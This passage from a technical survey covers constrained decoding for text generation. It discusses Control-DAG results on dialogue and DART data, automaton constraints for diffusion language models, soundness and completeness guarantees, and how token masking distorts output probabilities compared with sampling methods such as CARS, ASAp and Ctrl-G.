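Chen, Lin and colleagues added the constraints one at a time and then all together. They tested ordinary autoregressive T5-small for comparison. BLEURT is a learned measure of how well a text matches the reference. The brevity penalty is the factor by which BLEU lowers the score of output that is too short overall.

| Model and search | Slot error rate (%) | Responses with out-of-vocabulary words (%) | Brevity penalty | BLEU | BLEURT |
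|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, beam search | 0.12 | 0 | 1.00 | 29.1 | 70.2 |
| T5, beam search with required names | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 22.5 | 65.6 |
| DA-T5, greedy | 46.3 | 29.7 | 0.92 | 18.3 | 56.0 |
| DA-T5, shortest path | 34.8 | 12.2 | 0.44 | 13.0 | 53.8 |
| Shortest path with required names | 0 | 11.0 | 0.58 | 20.2 | 58.1 |
| Shortest path with vocabulary constraint | 47.5 | 0 | 0.45 | 14.1 | 54.0 |
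| Shortest path with length control | 45.8 | 21.9 | 1.00 | 20.8 | 58.5 |
| Control-DAG (all three) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 22.9 | 60.0 |

The unconstrained shortest path has a lower BLEU score than greedy decoding's output, although it is more probable. Its brevity penalty of 0.44 means the output is only about 55% as long as the references. Without the penalty, its BLEU would be about 30, so the words in its output match the references well. Length control removes the penalty but raises the share of responses with out-of-vocabulary words from 12.2% to 21.9%, because longer texts give the model more chances to join the wrong word pieces.

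Each constraint removes only the error it targets, so both are needed to remove both errors. Control-DAG also has the highest BLEU and BLEURT scores of any DA-T5 search in the table. Chen, Lin and colleagues also adapted dynamic beam allocation to the graph. This method also included every name and scored almost as well, with a BLEU of 21.7, but 19.2% of its responses contained out-of-vocabulary words.

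Control-DAG compares less well with ordinary T5. With beam search, T5 missed only 0.12% of the required values, never wrote an out-of-vocabulary word, and scored 29.1 BLEU. Control-DAG therefore repairs errors that the autoregressive model rarely makes, and its text is worse by both quality measures. The reason to use it is speed, which a later section covers.

Forcing the names into T5's output removed the last 0.12% of errors but cut BLEU from 29.1 to 22.5. Since almost every response already had its names, the loss must come mainly from the change in the search. T5 used a beam of five, and a single restaurant name such as "Baan Thai House & Wine Bar" can have more tokens than that. With a beam this small, dynamic beam allocation tends to place required tokens too early. In an example from the graph version, the date, time and restaurant come directly after "Please confirm:", and then the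 date and time are repeated. The two constrained systems have almost the same BLEU (22.5 for T5 and 22.9 for the graph version), but T5 scores 5.6 points higher on BLEURT.

### Results on DART

DART has no list of values that the text must copy exactly. Chen, Lin and colleagues therefore searched the training data for relations whose subject or object always appears word for word in the reference text, and required the output to contain those strings. The error rate on DART is the share of responses missing at least one required string.

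| Model and search | Responses missing a required string (%) | Responses with out-of-vocabulary words (%) | BLEU | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, beam search | 3.9 | 3.2 | 31.9 | 72.8 |
| T5, beam search with required strings | 0 | 3.3 | 29.3 | 70.5 |
| DA-T5, greedy | 39.5 | 48.9 | 18.2 | 45.0 |
| DA-T5, shortest path | 45.4 | 27.3 | 10.8 | 42.1 |
| Shortest path with required strings | 0 | 24.4 | 14.4 | 46.8 |
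| Shortest path with vocabulary constraint | 45.1 | 0 | 7.7 | 39.3 |
| Control-DAG | 0 | 0 | 19.0 | 46.8 |

Control-DAG again removes both kinds of error, and here even T5 produces some out-of-vocabulary words. But Control-DAG's output is barely better than that of greedy decoding, which scores 18.2 BLEU and 45.0 BLEURT. Constrained T5 is ahead by 10 points of BLEU and 24 of BLEURT. The constraints guarantee that certain strings appear and that every word is permitted, but they can't make up for the underlying model's lack of fluency.

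### Why the vocabulary constraint lost names

On the dialogue set, the vocabulary constraint alone raised the slot error rate from 34.8% to 47.5%. Chen, Lin and colleagues don't explain the rise, but it could happen because this constraint permits the names without requiring them. If the best path contains a correct name and a forbidden word, the search rejects the whole path, and the best remaining path may not contain the name.

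But rejecting out-of-vocabulary words can't account for the whole increase. Only 12.2% of the original responses contained such a word. Even if all of them had included every required name and the constraint had removed every name, the slot error rate would have risen by only about 12.2 points, unless those responses had more names than average. It rose by 12.7 points, so the constraint must also have changed many responses that had no out-of-vocabulary word by the paper's measure.

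The likely reason is that the decoder and the evaluation used very different word lists. To build the decoder's dictionary, Chen, Lin and colleagues took the most frequent words in the training texts until they covered 90% of all word occurrences, which gave 1,129 words. The evaluation list has 19,126 because it includes every word in the dataset, including the test texts, and every word in the slots' names, values and descriptions. Adding the test words to the decoder's dictionary would have leaked information about the answers. A word missing from the evaluation list counted as out of vocabulary only if a spelling checker confirmed it.

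About one word in ten in the training texts was therefore outside the decoder's dictionary. The search could output such a word only as part of a name in the input, although the evaluation would have accepted it anywhere. This ruled out good sentences that had a correct name and one uncommon word.

Other causes may have contributed. The automaton accepts a name only when it is split into tokens as the tokenizer would split it, so it rejects a correctly spelled name made of other tokens. A name inside a non-word also counts as a match until the constraint removes it. Shorter output is not the cause, since the brevity penalty hardly changed (0.44 and 0.45).

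On DART, the vocabulary constraint barely changed the share of responses with missing strings (45.1% against 45.4%), but the texts became shorter and BLEU fell from 10.8 to 7.7. In both cases, the small dictionary makes it easy to reach zero out-of-vocabulary words, but it also excludes many ordinary words.

### Automata and diffusion language models

Since 2025, researchers have applied the same kind of search to diffusion language models. These models start from a row of masked positions and predict a probability distribution for each position, all at once. They keep some of the predicted tokens, mask the others again and repeat until every position has a token. They don't reliably include required words by themselves. In a test in *Reward-Weighted Sampling* (2025), they used an average of 3.6 to 3.7 of four given keywords.

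A token mask for each position is not enough, because the model fills several positions at once. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) gives an example in which "1." and ".1" are both valid numbers. The full stop is valid in either position, but a decoder that chooses the token for each position separately can write the invalid "..".

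Within one step, though, the predictions form a very simple graph, a chain with one vertex per position. Suppose only "1." and ".1" are allowed, and the model gives these invented probabilities:

| Position | "." | "1" |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Second | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The most probable pair is "..", at 0.33, but intersecting the chain with the constraint leaves only ".1", at 0.27, and "1.", at 0.22. *DINGO* (Suresh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) finds the more probable of the two with a table like the one in the "noon" example, which holds the best partial text for each position and automaton state. Dang and Ermon's method can also draw a random sample, which would be ".1" 55% of the time and "1." 45% of the time.

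DINGO guarantees only that the output is the beginning of some acceptable text, because the model may add more blocks of tokens later. This does not ensure that a required word appears. If the text must contain "noon", every output meets the condition, because the word could still come later. Dang and Ermon require the automaton to finish in an accepting state, which does guarantee the word.

Their experiments constrain formats, not words. With random sampling, 31.2% of the function calls that the diffusion model Dream-7B wrote for one benchmark matched the required format, and 22.3% were correct. The constraint raised these figures to 100% and 69.0%. Another model, LLaDA-8B, already followed the format on 81.5% of mathematical word problems with greedy decoding. There, the constraint changed accuracy only from 49.6% to 49.2%.

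Some methods for diffusion models enforce constraints without searching the intersection for the best text. *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars* (2025) handles richer constraints, such as the grammar of a programming language, by checking whether a partly filled text can still become acceptable. According to *Lookahead-then-Verify* (2026), the program builds an automaton for all texts that fit the tokens chosen so far, intersects it with the grammar, and accepts a new token only if the intersection isn't empty. This test shows that an acceptable text exists, but not which one is most probable. *Constrained Discrete Diffusion* (2025) repeatedly moves the model's samples back into the set of acceptable texts, without using automata. It reports no violations on requirements such as a sentence whose third-to-last word is "mankind".

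Control-DAG intersects a single graph with the constraints once, but a diffusion model produces new probabilities after each step, so a search that is exact at every step may not be exact overall. *Twist, Don't Tilt* (Thimmaiah, Marinov and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a three-token text that must consist of any number of *a*'s followed by at least one *b*. The last token is already *b*, and the model gives *a* and *b* equal probability in each of the first two positions. It fills the middle position next.

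If the middle token is *b*, either first token is acceptable. If the middle token is *a*, the first must also be *a*, which has a probability of 0.5. An exact step therefore chooses *a* for the middle with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or one third. But once the middle token is *a*, the model raises the probability of *a* in the first position to 0.9. The correct probability for the middle *a* was therefore 0.9/(0.9 + 1), or about 47%. Thimmaiah and colleagues correct the error by running several generations in parallel and reweighting each one whenever the model's estimate changes. In this example, the weight of the generation with *a* in the middle rises by a factor of 0.9/0.5.

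The doubling of states with each required item affects diffusion models too. Earlier exact methods for structured records avoided it by fixing the order of the fields, which excludes valid outputs that the model may prefer. *DConstrain* (Cao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the list of fields already written outside the automaton and updates it during decoding, so the program doesn't have to prepare for combinations that never occur. On a function-calling benchmark, allowing any order raised DiffusionGemma's accuracy from 37.3% to 81.6%.

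## What is guaranteed about the output text

By definition, no returned output violates a hard constraint, but a decoder that never returns anything also meets this guarantee. Users also need to know whether the decoder always returns an output, whether it can produce every acceptable text, and whether its output is the best available.

### Four properties

*ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines soundness and completeness for any constraint on strings. Its system constrains computer programs, but the definitions also apply to words. The other two properties below concern the search.

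| Property | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Soundness | Every text the decoder returns satisfies the constraint |
| Completeness | Every text that satisfies the constraint has some chance of being the one returned |
| Termination with an answer | If an acceptable text exists, the decoder stops and returns one |
| Optimality | The returned text is the most probable one that satisfies the constraint |

A decoder cannot be both complete and optimal if the acceptable texts differ in probability, because an optimal decoder always returns the most probable acceptable text and a complete one must sometimes return less probable ones.

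Nagy and colleagues describe a general decoder that keeps a list of candidate texts and removes one at a time. If the text has ended, the decoder returns it if it satisfies the constraint. If the text is unfinished, a program called a monitor checks whether any continuation could satisfy the constraint. If one could, the decoder adds the text's one-token extensions to the list. Otherwise, it discards the text. If the list becomes empty, the decoder reports failure.

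The final test makes this decoder sound, meaning that it returns only acceptable texts, even if the monitor makes errors. Accepting partial texts that cannot be completed acceptably wastes time, and rejecting others that could be prevents the decoder from producing some acceptable outputs. When a finite automaton defines the constraint, a monitor can avoid both errors by checking whether an accepting state is still reachable. No monitor can avoid both for type-correct TypeScript programs, which Nagy and colleagues also study.

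Greedy decoding always returns the same text, so it can't be complete if several texts are acceptable. Nagy and colleagues therefore define a relative version of completeness, which requires that adding the constraint not make any acceptable text less likely. They prove that this holds for two common sampling methods, which draw from either the *k* most probable tokens or the smallest set of top tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold.

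Beam search does not guarantee that adding a constraint will preserve an output that already satisfied it. When the constraint removes one hypothesis, another takes its place and may lead the search to a different text.

### Comparing the methods

The table applies when a mask blocks exactly the tokens that can't lead to an acceptable text and the decoder samples from all the remaining tokens.

| Method | Sound? | Complete? | Always gives an answer? | Optimal? |
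|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token mask with sampling | Yes, for texts that end with the end marker | Yes, for texts that tokens can spell within the length limit | No; the text may reach the limit unfinished | No; sampling doesn't look for the most probable text |
| State-based search | Yes; it returns only finished texts from accepting states | No; it always returns the same text | No; finished texts can lose their places to unfinished ones | No; each beam drops hypotheses |
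| Grid beam search | Yes; it returns only finished texts from the top row | No; it always returns the same text | No; the top row may contain no finished text at the limit | No; texts with different required words compete |
| Dynamic beam allocation | Yes; it blocks the end marker until all required tokens have appeared | No; it always returns the same text | No; the model may not end the text before the limit | No; all banks share one small beam |
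| Pruned graph intersection | Yes; every complete path satisfies the constraints | No; it always returns the same text | No; it always stops, but pruning may leave no path | No; pruning and the length search are approximate |

Reaching the required words is rarely difficult. In both grid search and state-based search, every hypothesis has a continuation that is one token closer to meeting the requirements. Papay and Klinger therefore conclude that some candidate with all the required words will always appear, though not necessarily the best one.

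Constrained decoding may fail to produce a finished text. Hokamp and Liu's implementation of grid search considers only the required tokens and the model's ten most probable next tokens. If the end marker is never among those ten, no text is finished and the algorithm has nothing to return. Post and Vilar say that dynamic allocation returns the best finished text, but their pseudo-code for the surrounding beam search returns the first text in the beam, finished or not. A program that followed the pseudo-code literally could reach the length limit and return a text without its required words.

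State-based search can avoid the problem by including the end marker in the automaton, as in the earlier example that requires "cat" and "politician" before the text ends. Finished acceptable texts then have their own state and therefore their own beam. If the shortest acceptable text has five tokens, including the end marker, the search is guaranteed to have found a finished acceptable text after five steps.

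A decoder can also keep running after it has finished a text. Post and Vilar's decoder stops early only when every hypothesis in the beam has ended. In one translation, it had four finished texts by step 14 but continued to step 41, filling the remaining places in the beam with strings of meaningless symbols. Pruning prevents this by removing hypotheses far less probable than the best finished one. Since this pruning starts only when a finished text exists, it can't leave the decoder without one.

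### Constraints that no text can satisfy

Two reasonable constraints can contradict each other. A booking service might ban the word "wine" from its messages and then have to confirm a table at Baan Thai House & Wine Bar. The intersection of the two automata then has no path from the start state to an accepting state. A program can check for this before decoding by following the transitions from the start state, without calling the model.

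If no text can satisfy the constraints and nobody checks for this beforehand, the result depends on the method. Nagy and colleagues' decoder, with an accurate monitor, rejects the empty text and reports failure immediately. State-based search keeps running with an empty accepting beam until it reaches the length limit.

A program that combines grid search with a separate token mask could return a forbidden word if that word is also required. Grid search looks up the probability of each required token directly. If the mask has set that probability to zero, the hypothesis gets the lowest possible score but still moves up a row. Every text in the top row contains the forbidden word, so all of them tie at the lowest score and the program may return any of them. Intersecting the constraints first prevents this.

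If a required name is outside the permitted vocabulary, no text can meet both constraints. For example, a reading text for beginners can't mention Rihanna if it may use only 1,000 listed words and her name isn't one of them. Control-DAG avoids this by adding the names in each input to the permitted vocabulary. This loosens the vocabulary constraint, so a publisher has to decide whether unfamiliar names are acceptable for beginners.

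### When the length limit comes too early

A token mask ensures that the text so far can still be extended to one the constraint accepts, but doing so may take more tokens than the token limit allows. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) therefore limits its soundness theorem to samples that end with the end marker. The proof by Koo and colleagues has the same restriction, because their decoding loop can reach its last step before the text is finished.

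A decoder can prevent this by comparing distances. Let *d*(*q*) be the smallest number of tokens, including the end marker, that lead from state *q* to an accepted, finished text. If the text has *t* tokens and the limit is *T*, the decoder should allow the token *w* only if

$$d(\delta(q, w)) \le T - t - 1.$$

For example, if the text must contain "gets cold" and the limit is six tokens, including the end marker, the decoder needs three tokens for "gets", "cold" and the end marker. After "it is dark", exactly three tokens remain. Adding "and" would leave only two, so the decoder blocks it and allows only "gets". The result is "it is dark gets cold", which satisfies the constraint and ends on time but is ungrammatical.

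*Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (2026) uses another method, accepting-path decoding. The decoder starts with one complete, acceptable text that fits the budget and keeps it as a fallback. It departs from this text only when the model ranks another token higher and the program has verified a complete ending for that token too. If the program fails to find such an ending, the decoder may have to reject a good token, but it can always finish an acceptable text within the budget.

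Models that reason in writing before they answer need enough tokens for both the reasoning and the answer. In *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026), the model must reproduce a given text exactly, with labels added. The constraint applies only after a marker that ends the reasoning. If the model runs out of tokens while still reasoning, the answer is empty.

This design can also fail with models that don't always reason before answering. If the model answers immediately, the program keeps waiting for the closing marker and never applies the constraint. *Constrained Tagging* fixes this by constraining the first token to be either the marker that opens the reasoning or a valid start to the answer.

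### Dead ends and pruned paths

The decoder can also get stuck before it reaches the token limit. In the earlier example where the only allowed strings were "food" and "form", the token "for" led to a dead end because no token supplied the "m". The mask then blocks every token, so there are no probabilities to sample from. The program has to report an error or go back to an earlier choice.

Proofs of correctness often exclude this case by assumption. Nagy and colleagues assume that the tokens can spell any string. Bhat, Dandu and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, assume that every character is itself a token. Both assumptions may hold for a model's full set of tokens but fail once a user blocks some of them.

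Pruning a graph can remove a transition needed to include all the required names. For example, a graph may have two routes from start to finish, one through a vertex that can produce "Rihanna" and the other through a vertex that can produce "Loud". If pruning removed the transition between these vertices, each name can still appear by itself, but no path contains both. Control-DAG restores some missing tokens of required names but never restores transitions, so the intersection of this graph with a constraint requiring both names would be empty.

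Control-DAG's length control also limits the search to texts up to five tokens above the target length or one and a half times the target, whichever is lower. For a target of 20 tokens, the maximum is 25. The target depends only on the length of the input, so if the shortest acceptable path has 26 tokens, the search finds nothing. If pruning or the length limit leaves no acceptable path, a program can detect this and retry with less pruning or a higher limit, but the published algorithm doesn't retry.

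### Names hidden inside longer words

Soundness applies to the constraint as written, which may not be what the user meant. Control-DAG represents a required phrase *c* by the pattern "anything, then *c*, then anything". In an example from Chen and colleagues, the output must contain the song "California King Bed", the performer "Rihanna" and the album "Loud". Their version of dynamic beam allocation produced a message containing "California King Loudd Bed by Rihanna by California King Beder" and gave the album as "Louer Bed".

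Chen and colleagues mark this response as having no slot error. The song title appears only inside "California King Beder", and the album title only inside "Loudd", but a test for the exact string finds both because it ignores extra letters at either end. The search and the evaluation use the same loose definition of a match, so the evaluation can't reveal the problem. In another example, the output "peachtreee station" does count as an error for "peachtree station", because the extra letter interrupts the string.

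Invented words are easy to spot, but some errors that pass the test are not. A message that should give the time as "1:30 pm" would also pass if it said "11:30 pm", because that contains the required string.

The repair is to require a word boundary on each side. If *S* stands for any space or punctuation mark and a question mark makes the part before it optional, the pattern over characters becomes

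$$(\Sigma^* S)?\; c\; (S\, \Sigma^*)?$$

The phrase must now have a separator or the start of the text before it, and a separator or the end of the text after it. "Loudd" and "11:30 pm" no longer match.

In an automaton that reads tokens, the leading space in the first token often supplies the left boundary. The right boundary needs one more state, because the decoder can't tell whether a word is complete until it reads the next token. If "Loud" with a leading space is a single token, the transitions are:

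| State | Next token continues the word | Next token is "Loud" with a space | Next token is a separator, starts another word or ends the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not found | Not found | Waiting | Not found |
| Waiting | Not found | Found | Found |
| Found | Found | Found | Found |

When the model writes "Loud" and then "d", the automaton returns to "Not found" and the requirement is still unmet. The extra state combines with the states for the other requirements, so three one-token names need 20 states instead of eight.

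Control-DAG's vocabulary constraint would reject "Beder" and "Loudd" because they aren't words. But it would accept "Louder" if the dictionary contained it, so a required string could still match inside a longer word. Checking for word boundaries can also fail with numbers. If a full stop counts as a separator, the price "4" still matches inside "4.50".

Constrained decoding also enforces only the details specified as required. In one of Chen and colleagues' restaurant examples, the input marks the name, city, date and time for exact copying, but not the number of seats. The response generated with dynamic allocation includes all four marked values but omits the party of two.

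### Zero errors and proofs

If an operator tests a system on 3,000 responses and finds no missing names, the true error rate may still be above zero. If errors are independent and occur at rate *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* responses is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, or 0.1% here. The operator can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.1%, if real requests resemble the test set. An error rate of 0.1% would mean about 1,000 errors in a million responses.

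GreatGramma is an algorithm that computes token masks for formats such as JSON. Bhat and colleagues proved that its mask allows a token exactly when some continuation leads to an acceptable text, and allows the end marker exactly when the text is already acceptable. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. The proof covers every input that meets its assumptions, including inputs that no test contains.

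Writing the proof revealed an error in the published algorithm. For example, the pattern (ab)*a accepts "a", "aba" and "ababa". After "ab", the automaton is back in its start state. The published version allowed the end marker in that state so that an empty text could end, and therefore also accepted "ab". The corrected version uses a separate start state that the automaton never re-enters. A test set without a pattern of this kind would not have revealed the error.

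The proof requires single-character tokens and a separator, such as a line break, that always ends the current unit and that the grammar otherwise ignores. Python and YAML may not qualify, because spaces and line breaks affect their meaning. The proof also assumes that the format's rules were written down correctly. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) adds that a mask doesn't guarantee that the text will end or that its content is correct.

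A proof guarantees that every finished response contains the specified strings, as long as its assumptions hold and the software implements the algorithm correctly. Three search methods that should never omit a required word still fell short of 100% in the CommonGen comparison, possibly because of problems in the set-up.

Nagy and colleagues showed that a correct final test is enough for soundness, which allows a much simpler safeguard. The operator can run a separate program that checks each finished text for the required names, matching at word boundaries, and withholds any text that fails. The operator can then state that no message goes out without its names, even if the decoder has bugs, though some requests may get no answer.

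## Whether constrained output follows the model's own probabilities

A sound decoder returns only texts that satisfy the constraint, but it may return some of them far more often than it should given the model's probabilities. This matters most to people who sample many outputs, for example to test a program on varied inputs. It can also make a single answer worse, because the distortion favours texts that the model would rarely generate.

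### The exact rule for the next token

The target distribution from the first section removes all unacceptable texts and keeps the rest in proportion. With the prompt left out of the notation, it is

$$p(y \mid C) = \frac{p(y)\cdot \mathbf{1}\{y \in C\}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y' \in C} p(y').$$

*Z* is the probability that the unconstrained model generates an acceptable text. Dividing by *Z* makes the remaining probabilities add up to one. Statisticians call this "conditioning" the model on the constraint.

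To sample from this distribution one token at a time, the decoder needs to know how likely each partial text is to end well. Let *h*(*u*) be the probability that the model, continuing freely from the partial text *u*, finishes with an acceptable text. By Bayes' rule, the next token *v* should then have the probability

$$p(v \mid u, C) = p(v \mid u)\cdot\frac{h(uv)}{h(u)}.$$

The denominator is the same for every token, so the decoder multiplies each token's ordinary probability by *h*, the chance of an acceptable ending after it, then rescales the results. *Attention Meets Reachability* calls *h* the survival probability. A token mask replaces *h* with a much cruder number, which is 1 if any acceptable ending exists, however improbable, and 0 if none does.

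### How masking distorts the output

In a simple example, a model writes two tokens, and the constraint requires the text to end in *x*. The first token is *a* with probability 0.9 or *b* with probability 0.1. After *a*, the second token is *x* with probability 0.01 or *y* with probability 0.99. After *b*, it is always *x*.

| Text | Probability without constraint | Conditioned on the constraint | With a mask at each step |
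|---|---|---|---|
| ax | 0.009 | 8.3% | 90% |
| ay | 0.891 | 0 | 0 |
| bx | 0.100 | 91.7% | 10% |

The acceptable texts have a total probability of 0.109, so conditioning gives "ax" a probability of 0.009/0.109 and "bx" 0.1/0.109. The mask allows both *a* and *b* at the first step, because *x* can follow either, so *a* keeps its probability of 0.9. After *a*, the mask allows only *x*, whose probability rises from 0.01 to 1. The exact rule would have multiplied 0.9 by 0.01 at the first step, before the decoder chose *a*.

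Both methods return only valid texts, because validity depends on which texts have a probability above zero and not on how large it is. More generally, if the allowed tokens at step *t* have a combined probability of $\alpha_t$ before rescaling, masking produces an acceptable text *y* with probability

$$q(y) = \frac{p(y)}{\alpha_1 \alpha_2 \cdots \alpha_T}.$$

Masking would be exact if this product were the same for every acceptable text. In the example it is 0.01 for "ax" and 1 for "bx", so masking raises the probability of "ax" relative to "bx" by a factor of 100. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) measures the distortion at each step as log(1/$\alpha_t$), which is zero when the model was already certain to choose an allowed token.

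The effect also appears in real models. *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested the language model Mixtral-8x7B with a constraint that accepts 00000 and any five-digit binary string that starts with 1. The prompt asked for a binary string ending in 1. About 90% of the model's strings did so without the constraint, but only 30% did with masking, because every string that began with 0 had to become 00000. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) points out that if a model gave all 17 permitted strings the same probability, and 0 and 1 were equally likely as the first digit, masking would produce 00000 half the time instead of once in 17.

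Word constraints can cause the same problem. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which no word may have more than five letters and the decoder has reached "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg". Every word so far is short enough, but the only natural continuation, "mortgage", is too long.

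When a word is required, the mask blocks only the end marker until the word has appeared, so it doesn't steer the text toward that word. Zhang and colleagues asked for a sentence ending in "in the park". Masking alone produced a broken sentence ending in "an heavily secured.in the park". Their system, Ctrl-G, which estimates *h*, produced "A man and a woman are walking in the park".

### Why the exact rule is out of reach

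Computing *h* directly requires adding up the probabilities of all acceptable continuations, whose number grows exponentially with length. *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling* (2024) notes that this is intractable even for a sentence that must end in "dog".

Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, prove that no shortcut works for every model, unless some famously hard counting problems are easy. Their proof starts from a logical formula with *m* true-or-false variables. They construct a model that first writes *m* random digits, one for each variable. If these values make the formula true, the model ends the text immediately. Otherwise it writes one more token first. Each next-token probability is easy to compute, because checking a formula for given values is easy. But the probability that the text ends right after the *m*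 digits is

$$\frac{\text{number of solutions of the formula}}{2^m}.$$

Computing this probability would also give the number of solutions to the formula. Counting those solutions is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. The constraint only fixes the length, which a small automaton can enforce, so the difficulty comes from the model, whose next token may depend on everything before it.

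Training a new model to match the target doesn't avoid the problem in general. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) proves that, unless P = NP, some constrained distributions can't be matched exactly by any language model that computes each next-token probability in polynomial time. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) shows that an algorithm that can learn about the model only by querying it needs at least 2^(*D*−1) queries on average for some tasks with strings of *D* binary digits. All these results concern the worst case, with models built to be difficult. The target for an ordinary language model and word constraint may be much easier to approximate.

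Following the model's own probabilities is easy in some cases. If the text must begin with a given phrase, the decoder starts from that phrase. If the model has a finite memory, a program can combine the model's states with those of the constraint automaton and compute *h* exactly. Dang and Ermon prove that their sampler is exact within one step of a diffusion model, where the predictions for different positions are independent. The sampler draws the automaton's state at the midpoint of the text, then treats each half in the same way until it reaches single tokens.

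### Beam search has a different aim

The constrained searches in earlier sections look for one probable text instead of sampling. In the two-token example, a beam search with two places correctly returns "bx" every time, because "bx" is the most probable acceptable text, while an exact sampler would return "ax" about once in twelve attempts. Grid search doesn't sample either, so its tendency to place common words first is a flaw in the search, separate from the distortion described here.

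Masking can still make a beam search rank hypotheses incorrectly if the program scores them by the rescaled probabilities. It would then rank "ax", at 0.9, above "bx", at 0.1. Summing the model's original log-probabilities prevents this. Greedy decoding with a mask returns "ax" either way, because it commits to *a* at the first step.

A hypothesis's probability is also a poor guide to whether it can still lead to a good completion. If any of 100 permitted names could come next, each with probability 0.01, choosing any one reduces the sequence's probability by 99%, even though the constraint rules out nothing. Lipkin and colleagues give this as a reason to track the combined probability of the allowed tokens, which is 1 here, instead of the probability of the sequence.

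### Discarding invalid texts and learning from them

Rejection sampling, which filters complete texts, keeps the correct proportions. Out of 1,000 draws in the two-token example, about 109 pass, of which 9 are "ax" and 100 are "bx". On average, each accepted text takes 1/*Z* draws, or about nine here.

*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) reduces the waste without losing exactness. Its method, CARS, stores the beginnings of invalid texts in a prefix tree and subtracts their probability from later draws. In the paper's example, the output must be a sum of zeros and ones, such as "1+0+1", and the model writes "0++". A simpler adaptive method would record only that "0++" is invalid. CARS also records every other token the constraint ruled out along the way, such as "+" at the start or a second digit right after the first. In this example, the simpler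 method removes about 9% of the model's total probability from later draws, and CARS removes more than 60%.

The accepted texts follow the target distribution exactly, because CARS never removes a valid text and keeps the relative probabilities of the remaining texts unchanged. The acceptance rate never falls. On some tasks that involved writing test files for database software, the simpler method still rejected over 99% of its texts after 1,000 samples, while CARS rejected 70% to 95% after 100.

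CARS should help less with required words. If a text must contain "noon" and has no tight length limit, almost any unfinished text can still be completed acceptably. The only invalid token CARS can then record is the end marker, at each point before "noon" appears. These records don't show when one opening is much less likely than another to lead to "noon".

Park and colleagues' method, adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures (ASAp), uses a similar tree but returns every text it generates. ASAp begins with ordinary masking, so its initial estimate of *h* is 1 for every partial text that could still become acceptable. After each sample, it works backward from the end of the text and lowers the estimates to account for tokens the mask blocked. If the first sample in the two-token example is "ax", the estimate for *a* falls from 1 to 0.01, and the next sample follows the correct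 distribution. If the first sample is "bx", the estimates stay the same.

Every ASAp output is therefore valid, but early ones can be badly distorted. The estimates never fall below the true values, and Park and colleagues prove that they converge to those values as the number of samples grows, provided the unconstrained model always eventually ends its text. But the theorem doesn't bound how many samples are needed to get close. Parys and colleagues object that users of such methods have no principled way to tell when the samples are good enough.

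In Park and colleagues' experiments, convergence was often slow. They drew 2,000 samples for each of 36 problems with the model Mistral-7B and compared each method's average with the value expected from the target distribution. A lower number in this table means a closer match:

| Task | Problems | Squared error with masking | Squared error with ASAp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that edit strings | 15 | 2.259 | 1.242 |
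| Programs that operate on binary numbers | 15 | 1.852 | 0.802 |
| Sentence parsing | 6 | 0.109 | 0.159 |

On one problem where ASAp converged quickly, 1,588 of its 2,000 samples were correct solutions, compared with 12 for masking. On another problem, where ASAp converged slowly, it produced 69 correct solutions, while masking produced 363.

### Estimating the future with a simpler model

A program can also estimate *h* with a second model simple enough for exact calculation. *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation* (Zhang, Dang and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach with GeLaTo, a system that uses a hidden Markov model. Such a model has a fixed number of hidden states. At each step it moves at random to its next state and produces a token with probabilities that depend only on that state. GeLaTo trains the hidden Markov model on texts sampled from the language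 model, so that it imitates the language model as closely as its limited memory allows.

GeLaTo handles only required words and phrases. Ctrl-G, its successor from 2024, accepts any deterministic finite automaton. It calculates the chance of an acceptable ending for every combination of hidden state *z* and automaton state *s*, working backward from the last position:

$$h_t(z, s) = \sum_{z'} p(z' \mid z) \sum_{v} p(v \mid z')\, h_{t+1}\big(z', \delta(s, v)\big).$$

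At the last position, *h* is 1 if *s* is an accepting state and 0 otherwise. During decoding, Ctrl-G averages these values over the hidden states that could have produced the text so far. It then multiplies the resulting estimate for each token by the language model's own probability for that token. The simpler model is used only to estimate how likely the constraint is to be met, so the text's fluency comes from the language model. A new constraint requires a new calculation but no new training.

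The output always satisfies the constraint, because any token that leaves no acceptable ending within the length limit gets an estimate of exactly zero. Its distribution, however, is only approximate. In the two-token example, suppose the simpler model estimates the chance of *x* after *a* as 0.02 instead of 0.01. The weights at the first step are then 0.018 for *a* and 0.1 for *b*, and "ax" appears 15% of the time instead of 8.3%, which is still far closer to the target than the 90% that masking gives.

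GeLaTo's formula also assumes that, given the text so far, meeting the constraint is independent of fluency. This assumption fails if the language model has learned to use keywords listed in its prompt. For such models, GeLaTo instead uses a weighted geometric mean of the two models' predictions, a practical compromise that no longer follows the exact rule.

On the CommonGen benchmark, Ctrl-G and GeLaTo both included every given concept in every test sentence. With versions of GPT-2 not trained to use keywords, Ctrl-G scored 31.5 BLEU, GeLaTo 29.0 and NeuroLogic with lookahead 28.6. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain over GeLaTo to a larger hidden Markov model, which a more efficient algorithm made practical.

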